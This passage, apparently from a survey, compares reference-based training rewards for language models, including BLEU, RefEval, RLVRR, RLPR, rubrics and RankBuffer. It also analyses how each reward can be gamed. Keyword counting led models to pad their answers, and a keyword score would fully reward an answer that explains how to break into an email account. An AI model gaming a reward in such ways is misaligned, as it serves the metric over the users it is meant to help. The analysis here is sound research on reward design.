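Selecting hard prompts made a large difference. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 when trained with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with easy ones. The score with easy prompts was slightly below the model's score before training.

A possible explanation is that the untuned model sometimes ignores the prompt. When the researchers asked it for headlines about a bio-energy discovery, it wrote a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, with some Korean mixed in. Prompts with very low BLEU scores may often cause such failures. The eight samples for such a prompt would then include both nonsense and real attempts, which BLEU can easily separate. On an easy prompt, all eight answers may be adequate and differ in BLEU only because of their wording. Dividing by the standard deviation gives these accidental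 differences as much weight as the difference between nonsense and a proper answer.

The choice of references mattered almost as much. With the hardest 1,000 prompts, the averages for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Source of the references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 45.3 |
| Tulu 3 and four models together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
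| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini was the highest-ranked of these models on Chatbot Arena, but training on its references produced almost no improvement. Its references averaged about 670 tokens, compared with 300 for Claude's, and training cut answers off at 512 tokens. Against a 670-token reference, the brevity penalty multiplies the score of a 512-token answer by 0.73 and that of a 300-token answer by 0.29. The reward may therefore have taught the model to keep writing until it reached the limit.

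Chang and colleagues also tested whether references that agree better with human votes produce better trained models. They found a correlation of 0.34, which they call moderately strong. With only five reference models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the result is inconclusive.

BERTScore worked as well as BLEU as a training reward. With 1,000 hard prompts and five references each, the model scored 44.2 when trained with either metric and 41.6 when trained with the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L.

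### Creativity, facts and refusals

On WildBench's creative tasks, Qwen2.5-7B trained with BLEU to match one reference scored 66.7, nearly as well as the version trained with a reward model (67.2) and better than the one-pass SFT version (60.4). At 3 billion parameters, the BLEU-trained model scored three points below the reward-model version, and on Llama it scored three points above. The judge scored each answer separately, so a model that gave everyone much the same story could still do well.

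The BLEU-trained model scored highest or tied for highest on all three sets of factual questions. Chang and colleagues used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. On LongFact, whose questions need long answers, the BLEU-trained model scored 89.0, the reward-model version 87.0 and the SFT version 81.6. On questions from a history forum, the scores were 54.2, 50.5 and 51.4, in the same order. On FreshQA, which has shorter factual questions, BLEU and the reward model tied at about 60.5, well ahead of SFT at 45.0. Matching a good reference may reward correct names and figures, which would explain these results, though the first two sets had only 100 questions each.

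VeriScore makes mistakes of its own. When asked for the age of the world's oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, but each gave a different birth date, and VeriScore accepted none of them. In the BLEU-trained model's answer, VeriScore accepted the claim that Tanaka was the oldest living person but rejected the claim that she was still alive.

The BLEU-trained Qwen models refused less often than the others. At 7 billion parameters, the rates were 2.3% for BLEU, 3.4% for SFT and 4.3% for the reward model. The researchers counted refusals by keyword matching, which can miss some. Because the benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary requests, a lower rate may mean less over-refusal, but it can't show whether the models still decline harmful requests.

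For the human evaluation, two co-authors who had not helped set up the task compared two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts. One version was trained with BLEU and the other with a reward model, and the annotators didn't know which had written each answer. One annotator judged the BLEU-trained version's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model-trained version's answer in 47.5% of cases. The evaluation rules out a large drop in quality from using BLEU, but it can't establish that the two versions are equally good.

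### Weaker results in later studies

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a different reference-based reward in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* and included BLEU as a baseline. They trained on 10,000 prompts and averaged scores from five instruction-following benchmarks. Their averages are on a different scale from those of Chang and colleagues.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
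|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |

BLEU again produced large gains on the untuned Qwen models, but this time it always trailed SFT. It also left Llama slightly worse than before, but it was clearly better than random rewards, which almost destroyed the same model's performance. Replacing the reward model with BLEU only cut the average training step from 132 seconds to 122, because most of the time goes on other work such as generating the answers.

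Shi, Liu and colleagues used overlap to choose preference pairs in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). They collected references from DeepSeek-V3 for 60,000 prompts and trained two models on them with SFT. Each model then wrote five answers to every prompt. They used a metric to pick the best and worst answers, which became the chosen and rejected responses for a round of DPO. The ROUGE score is the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which count single words and word pairs. ArmoRM is a reward model. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

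| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Training on overlap improved on SFT in all eight comparisons, but by less than training on the reward model did. The gap varied by benchmark. For Llama, ROUGE achieved about an eighth of the reward model's gain on AlpacaEval and three-fifths of it on Arena-Hard. If training on ROUGE made answers longer, AlpacaEval's length control could account for part of this difference, but the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of prompts.

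In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using ROUGE-L, BERTScore or a reward model as the reward. GPT-4 and four of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5, with the human scores covering 150 prompts.

| Training | GPT-4 | People | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
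| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 scored both overlap-trained models below the untuned one, while people scored them slightly above it. With 150 prompts, differences of 0.1 or less mean little, so the human scores suggest that overlap training changed little. GPT-4 gave its highest score to the model trained with the reward model, but people, who disliked its long answers, scored it well below both overlap-trained models. The raters did not see the models' names, but they were testing their own method against these baselines.

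This reversal matters for the other studies because most of their scores come from LLM judges. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for all four of their benchmarks, and Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. A judge that favors long answers may overrate a reward model that also favors them. Jiang and colleagues provide one check that doesn't depend on a judge, the IFEval benchmark, which uses fixed rules to test whether an answer follows instructions about, say, format. On Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU scored 39.5, SFT 42.3 and the reward model 43.2. The overall results follow the same order, so judge bias can't explain all of BLEU's deficit.

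### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement over SFT disappears when SFT gets enough training. Jiang and colleagues ran it for three passes, at four times the learning rate that Chang and colleagues used. The fairer comparison is therefore with Chang's longer SFT run, which also beat training with BLEU as the reward on both Qwen models.

The choice of prompts probably explains more. Jiang's team drew its 10,000 prompts at random. When Chang and colleagues used random prompts, BLEU training reached only 40.7, about five points below their longer SFT run. The comparison is rough because the SFT run used hard prompts, but it suggests that BLEU training would have scored below SFT in their own study if they had not selected hard prompts.

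The references also differed. Jiang and colleagues used responses from GPT-4o-mini, and the extra references they generated with that model averaged 652 tokens. That is close to the length of the Gemini references that worked so badly for Chang and colleagues, although Jiang's team allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens. One printed answer is consistent with long references causing harm. Asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the BLEU-trained model wrote a long paragraph and got the answer wrong, while the SFT model answered correctly in a sentence. But the model trained with the reward model also gave a long, wrong answer, so long references can't be the only cause of such failures.

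References can also be worse than what the model already writes. Li and colleagues took theirs from Reddit answers, web documents and an older OpenAI model. SFT on these references cut the 3B model's GPT-4 score by one point, which suggests they were poor examples. The overlap rewards did much less damage, probably because GRPO chooses among the model's own answers, while SFT trains the model to reproduce the reference word for word.

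Training with BLEU as the reward helped most for models with little or no prior instruction training, and it slightly lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A well-tuned model seldom writes nonsense, so there are fewer obvious failures for the training to remove.

Shi and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because overlap still helped models that had already been through SFT on strong references. Their method may have made better use of a noisy metric. It trained on only the best and worst of five answers, which leaves out small differences in the middle, and errors could average out over its 60,000 prompts. The researchers also searched for the best $\beta$ for each metric.

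### Why the models did not copy phrases

None of these modern models ended up writing strings of high-scoring fragments. GRPO gives the model a score for each answer but never shows it the reference, so the model could learn a reference's exact wording only by happening to sample it. Most of the studies' GRPO and DPO runs also went through the prompts just once, which left little chance to memorise anything. Whatever many references have in common, such as answering the question and using a suitable format, carries over to new prompts.

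A strong starting model helps because nearly all its samples are readable, so BLEU only has to rank readable texts. Llama-3.1-8B was not a strong enough starting point, so Chang and colleagues first trained it by SFT on all 50,000 prompts. In Li and colleagues' study, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did much worse than the 3B one. Its GPT-4 score fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L as the reward and to 2.47 with BERTScore.

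The BLEU-trained Qwen models picked up one stock phrase, "Certainly!", but not from the references, fewer than 1% of which contain it. The 3B model began 51.6% of its answers this way, and the 7B model 27.1%. Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a habit left over from pre-training. Samples that began with "Certainly!" may usually have gone on to answer the question, so training reinforced the opening along with the answer. The versions trained with a reward model picked up a similar habit of beginning with "Sure!".

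Li and colleagues' results show milder signs of the drift towards a consensus response. Models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to write generic answers. When asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, they gave a textbook definition of each one. Training on ROUGE-L also nearly doubled the share of repeated word pairs, from 4.7% to 8.6%. The researchers suspect that the rewards varied too little for the model to learn much from them. The average ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training.

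Jiang and colleagues tested variety by sampling five answers to each prompt and measuring how much they overlapped. The overlap score was 26.6 for the 3B model trained with BLEU and 23.9 for the version trained with a reward model, so the BLEU-trained model's answers were slightly more alike.

*Character-R1* (2026) trains role-playing models with overlap as a loose guide and only one part of the reward, alongside rewards for identifying which aspects of a character matter in a scene. Tang, Chen and colleagues expect overlap to help most early in training, when the model's replies are still far from the references in style. That fits the large gains on untuned models, and suggests reducing or stopping the overlap reward once the obvious failures are gone. Chang and colleagues' model scored no higher with 5,000 hard prompts (44.6) than with the hardest 1,000 (45.3). Training for ten passes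 and having people read samples after each one would test whether the answers eventually become more generic while BLEU continues to rise.

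## Using a reference without requiring its wording

Overlap rewards teach a model to avoid gross failures, but a reward model did better in most of the training experiments. A reference still contains facts that a reward model isn't given, such as a population figure or a dose. Several newer methods use those facts and accept other wordings. Each still has an implicit target, which can be closer to the reference than it first appears.

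### Showing the reference to an LLM judge

The simplest approach is to put the reference into the judge's prompt. Shi and colleagues wrote two such prompts, each with a reference and two candidate answers. With RefEval, the judge picks the candidate that better follows the user's instruction, using the reference as an example of a successful answer and to check facts. With RefMatch, the judge picks the candidate that "demonstrates closer similarity to the reference".

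RefMatch still differs from an overlap score because the judge must first identify which parts of the reference matter for the instruction. It should then ignore shared words and formatting in an answer that doesn't do what the user asked.

The researchers tried both prompts on 11 open models and five sets of answer pairs that people had already judged. GPT-4o supplied the references, and each model judged every pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human judgments.

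| Answer pairs | No reference | RefMatch | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural (ordinary instructions) | 83.4 | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| LLMBar-Adversarial (the worse answer looks attractive) | 67.8 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| MT-Bench | 70.9 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| InstruSum (summaries written to instructions) | 71.0 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| HREF | 75.4 | 80.4 | 82.7 |
| Average | 73.7 | 77.7 | 79.1 |

Instructions on how to use the reference matter as well as the reference itself. Two older prompts that included the reference but gave less guidance averaged 74.0% and 74.8%.

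Weak judges gained the most from RefEval, which raised the accuracy of Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, from 63.7% to 73.2%. Llama-3.1-70B only went from 85.6% to 85.9%, and one Qwen model got slightly worse. GPT-4o scored 86.8% without a reference. With references it had written itself, it scored 87.6% using RefEval and 84.6% using RefMatch. A strong judge can already recognise most good answers, so an instruction to look for similarity may only distract it.

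The averages leave out the prompts with many different good answers, where a reference should help least. Shi and colleagues used only five task types from HREF, the collection by Lyu and colleagues. They dropped brainstorming and open questions, partly because judgments on them are subjective.

Extra references added little. Letting a judge vote once per reference raised RefEval's accuracy from 78.2% to 78.9% on the four datasets other than HREF. Showing the judge three references at once and asking which answer best matched any of them gave 74.8%, below the 77.0% RefMatch achieved with a single reference.

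Human editing of the references raised GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval on the adversarial pairs from 86.8% to 88.4%. But the editor revised only 23 references, all for pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged, so the edits could hardly have lowered its score.

RefEval allows different wording and a different order, but penalises factual errors, missed requirements and long explanations that nobody asked for. It also has a rule that "extraneous content" beyond the reference "should be discouraged", as does RefMatch. If the reference is "Take the tablets with food twice a day", an answer that adds a warning about alcohol could lose to one that doesn't, even if the patient needs the warning. RefEval implicitly favours a short, accurate answer that covers what the reference covers and nothing more. RefMatch favours answers even closer to the reference, because the judge has to compare style as well as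 content.

### Training with RefEval

Shi and colleagues also used RefEval to choose preference pairs for DPO. They followed the same procedure as with ROUGE and BERTScore, except that each model judged its own answers. It compared all ten pairings of its five answers to each prompt, making 600,000 comparisons over the training set.

| Judge that chose the pairs | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
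|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model itself, with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

RefEval improved every score. It did about as well as the reward model ArmoRM on Llama and two to three points better on Qwen. It also beat ROUGE and BERTScore by a wide margin on AlpacaEval using the same references, so the references contained far more useful information than the overlap metrics captured.

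With references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3, Llama scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 42.6 and 41.7 when it judged without a reference. Most of the AlpacaEval drop relative to DeepSeek-V3's references occurred before RefEval was used, because SFT on the weaker references reached only 28.7, against 53.9 with DeepSeek-V3's. So a reference may help a judge even if it is a poor text to imitate. But the 16.6-point gain on Arena-Hard is larger than any gain with the better references, and should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

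The benefit also depended on the task. Both models gained substantially on coding and mathematics, where a judge can check a result against the reference. On creative tasks, Llama still gained considerably, but Qwen gained less. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more extensive post-training, which Llama had, to use a reference well on open-ended tasks, but this is a guess based on only two models.

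### Keywords and style checks

Jiang and colleagues train without a judge. Their method, RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), turns each reference into a set of small tests before training starts. A language model reads the question and lists the key points any answer must address. For each point, it then picks keywords of one or two words from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference, and the wording of the rest doesn't affect the content score.

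For key point $m$, let $K_z^m$ be the sequence of keywords as they occur in the reference $z$, with repeats, and $K_y^m$ the sequence in the answer $y$. With $M$ key points, the content score is

$$r_c = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m,K_y^m)}{\max\big(|K_z^m|,\,|K_y^m|\big)}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L. The score is highest when the answer uses the same keywords in the same order and equally often.

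For the request about a former partner's email account, suppose the reference is "I can't help with that, but an abuse helpline can advise you". There are two key points: declining, with the keyword "can't help", and naming a source of help, with the keyword "abuse helpline". A model answers, "I won't explain how to do this, but call an abuse helpline if you feel unsafe". It scores 0 for declining and 1 for the source of help, so

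$$r_c = \frac{0+1}{2} = 0.5$$

The answer does everything the reference does but scores only 0.5 because it says "won't explain". "I can help with that, but an abuse helpline can advise you" gets the same score. An answer that begins "I can't help admiring your persistence", explains how to break in and then mentions an abuse helpline would score 1. The keywords identify the topic of each key point, but not what the answer says about it.

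The second half of the reward is for style. A language model writes three to six short Python functions that check measurable features of the reference, such as its length, number of paragraphs or use of lists. It also gives each check a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If $c_n(y)$ is 1 when the answer passes check $n$ and 0 otherwise, the style score is

$$r_s = \sum_n w_n\,c_n(y)$$

The final reward is the average of $r_c$ and $r_s$. If the refusal above passes every style check, its reward is 0.75. The researchers dropped a training example if its own reference scored below 0.7 on both parts. This filter catches faulty tests, but it can't detect whether they would fail other good answers.

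RLVRR averaged 31.1 on the five instruction-following benchmarks with Qwen2.5-3B, 39.8 with Qwen2.5-7B and 46.3 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These averages are about seven to eight points higher than with BLEU as the reward, two to two and a half points higher than with the reward model, and slightly higher than with SFT on ten times as many examples. On IFEval, which needs no judge, RLVRR scored 47.8 with Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6 points more than training with the reward model did.

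Changing one part of the reward at a time shows where the gain comes from. These are averages for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Version of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full RLVRR, three references | 31.1 |
| One reference | 30.7 |
| No style checks | 28.3 |
| Keywords chosen at random | 27.0 |
| Style checks only | 18.1 |
| Share of keywords present, in place of the LCS formula | 17.8 |

The content score alone does much better than BLEU, which averaged 23.8, so much of the improvement comes from choosing the words that matter. Counting how many keywords appear fails badly because the model learns to write very long answers that include them all. In the LCS formula, repeating a keyword or using it out of order lowers the score, so padding is less likely to help.

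With several references, RLVRR takes the best match for each key point separately. A second reference containing "won't explain" would raise the refusal's content score from 0.5 to 1 and leave the offer of help at 0.5. But an answer can again combine references that contradict each other. The answer that doubles the dose of tablets, which pooled BLEU scored too highly, could match one reference on the morning dose and another on the evening dose. Using three references instead of one added only 0.4 points, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini wrote all three and tends to include the same content each time.

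RLVRR does not penalise changes between the keywords, even those that reverse the meaning, but it does penalise synonyms of the keywords. Its implicit target is an answer that mentions the reference's keywords in order, with a similar length and layout. This leaves some room for variety. In the researchers' test, answers from the model trained with RLVRR overlapped with one another about as much as those from the model trained with a reward model, and less than those from the model trained with BLEU.

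Jiang and colleagues use a refusal as an example of an answer with several requirements. They write that a safe response should explain the risk, decline, cite the relevant rule and offer an alternative. But their benchmarks cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and code, and none was designed to test refusals.

### Making the reference more probable

Two methods for reasoning tasks score the model's reasoning instead of its answer. After the model reasons about a question, the training program appends the reference answer to the reasoning and computes the probability the model assigns to that answer.

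Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. Let $z$ now stand for the reasoning, $y$ for an answer and $y^*$ for the reference answer. The reward is the probability of the reference, which equals the expected score under exact match:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\big] = \pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

The program can therefore compute the expected score without sampling and checking an answer, which makes the training signal less noisy. VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, from 59.8% to 67.2%. Using a trained checking model instead gave 65.9%.

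The equation requires a single correct string. Suppose the reference is "8/5" and, after sound reasoning, the model would write "8/5" 60% of the time and "1.6" otherwise. Both answers are correct, but the reward is 0.6, and training pushes the model towards writing the fraction. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. When they added equivalent correct answers to a set of mathematics problems, results improved slightly. They also kept only references shorter than seven tokens, which would exclude a sentence as short as "Take the tablets with food twice a day".

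*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) made the idea work for longer references by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the paper's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05, as a more expected synonym might, multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the score the reference gets without any reasoning, so an easily guessed answer scores low. On four general reasoning benchmarks, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 44.9 to 56.1. Using the product instead of the average cut the score on one science benchmark from 55.4 to 33.5.

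Averaging the probabilities of the reference's words, instead of multiplying them, reduces the penalty for an unexpected synonym, but it also makes a refusal harder to tell from an offer. For example, the five words of the reference "I can't help with that" might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 after reasoning that favours declining, and 0.6, 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 after reasoning that favours complying. The last three words are easy to predict in both cases because they follow "can't". The product is 90 times higher after the reasoning that favours declining, while the averages are 0.84 and 0.66. That gap between the averages may be enough if a group of samples contains both kinds of reasoning, but it shrinks as the refusal gets longer.

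Neither reward depends on the final answer that the model would write. RLPR samples an answer and reinforces it along with the reasoning, but sound reasoning gets the same reward whether that answer is good or poor. Both rewards implicitly favor reasoning that makes the reference likely, which suits questions with one short answer. When Jiang and colleagues used RLPR for open-ended requests, it averaged 27.5, 36.7 and 43.3 on their three models, barely better than SFT on the same number of examples.

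### Checklists drawn from a reference

A rubric is a list of criteria for a judge to check one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model read the question and the reference and write weighted criteria in four categories. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, important ones cover reasoning and completeness, optional ones cover style and extra depth, and pitfall criteria cover common mistakes. The prompt describes the reference as ideal but "not necessarily exhaustive", so an answer need not lose points for useful content that the reference lacks. This is nearly the opposite of RefEval's rule.

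In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model produces a substitute for a stored reference and turns it into yes-or-no criteria. In one example, the substitute recommends diet changes, exercise and a medical follow-up, and each recommendation can become a criterion. Scoring a response on each criterion separately is meant to reward content over style.

A rubric for the email request might contain "declines to explain how to enter the account" and "names a source of help". The answer with "won't explain" meets both criteria, while the answer that offers help fails the first, so the rubric separates two answers that RLVRR gave the same content score. But the criteria can still depend on choices specific to the reference. If the reference names a helpline and the criterion is "recommends a helpline", an answer that sends the user to the police fails it. The implicit target is an answer that meets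 every criterion, which may favour long answers that mention everything.

Jiang and colleagues also tested this approach, using GPT-4o-mini to check the criteria. It averaged 28.3, 37.2 and 43.5 on their three models, close to the reward model on the two Qwen models and below RLVRR on all three. RLVRR is their own method, and a stronger judge might have done better.

### Rewriting the reference for each answer

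*RevisEval* (2024) creates a reference by having a language model revise and improve the answer under evaluation. An LLM judge or an overlap metric then compares the original answer with the revised version.

This method gives an answer credit for its own approach. If a model suggests a separate celebration to someone who can't afford a wedding trip, the reviser can improve that suggestion instead of comparing it with a reference that suggests a phone call. The implicit target is an answer the reviser would leave unchanged, so the method penalises anything the reviser changes, including harmless differences in taste.

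An overlap metric is still weak for the final comparison, because the reviser's most important correction may be changing one word, such as "can" to "can't". An LLM judge could weight that change properly.

Two answers to the same prompt also get different references, so a dull answer that needs no changes may outscore an ambitious one that the reviser improves in several places, even if readers would prefer the ambitious one as it stands.

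### Ranking answers against earlier ones

Training can also compare answers with one another, so that no text serves as a template. *RankBuffer* (2026), released in September, keeps an ordered list of earlier answers to each prompt, from worst to best. An LLM judge places each new answer at a position in the list, then ranks any new answers that landed in the same gap. With a group of $G$ answers, the one in position $q$, counting up from 0 for the worst, gets a reward of

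$$r = -1 + \frac{2q}{G-1}$$

In a group of eight answers, the rewards run in equal steps from −1 to 1. A judge that scores answers one at a time might give most of them a 7 or an 8, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

An answer better than everything in the list ranks first and can join the list as the new best. By the end of training, answers that had entered at the top made up 82% of the list's highest tenth. The list's content matters as well as its order. When the judge saw only labels for the earlier answers, the trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 82.8 to 51.9.

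RankBuffer averaged 57.3 across four benchmarks, compared with 53.4 for the best method that scored answers separately. The best ranking method, which compared every pair of answers in a group, averaged 57.7 but used more than twice as many judge tokens as RankBuffer. RankBuffer used about three and a half times as many as ordinary GRPO with separate scores. The same Qwen model acted as judge in training and on all four benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from learning that judge's preferences.

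RankBuffer still relies partly on references. Each list starts with four answers from Nectar, a public collection of ranked responses, and another model wrote the rubrics after reading seven Nectar responses. A second version, which starts from the model's own answers, averaged 55.3, but it uses the same rubrics.

With ranking, an answer can differ from the stored answers without penalty unless the judge ranks it lower for the difference. The implicit target is whatever this judge, using these rubrics, ranks above all earlier answers. But a ranking only measures relative quality. If all eight answers to a harmful request comply, one of them still gets the top reward, and if all eight refuse equally well, the judge still has to put one last.

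### One helpful answer and one refusal

The table applies each method to two acceptable answers that are worded differently from their references. The first is a helpful answer, "Have them with breakfast and again with dinner", and its reference is "Take the tablets with food twice a day". For RLVRR, the keywords are "with food" and "twice". The second is the refusal containing "won't explain" from the email example. The numbers are calculated from the formulas, but the entries for methods that use a judge are expectations that assume the judge is competent.

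| Method | Helpful answer | Refusal | Implicit target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.43 | The reference's words in the same order |
| RefEval | Probably high | Probably high | A short, accurate answer that adds nothing to the reference |
| RefMatch | High if the judge accepts meals as "food" | High if the judge treats declining as essential | The reference's content and style |
| RLVRR, content score | 0 | 0.5 | The reference's keywords in order, in a similar layout |
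| RLPR and VeriFree | Wording not scored | Wording not scored | Reasoning that makes the reference likely |
| Rubric from the reference | Full marks if the criteria are general | Full marks if the criteria are general | An answer that meets every criterion |
| RevisEval with a judge | High if the reviser changes little | High if the reviser changes little | An answer the reviser would leave alone |
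| RankBuffer | Depends on the other answers | Depends on the other answers | An answer the judge places above all earlier ones |
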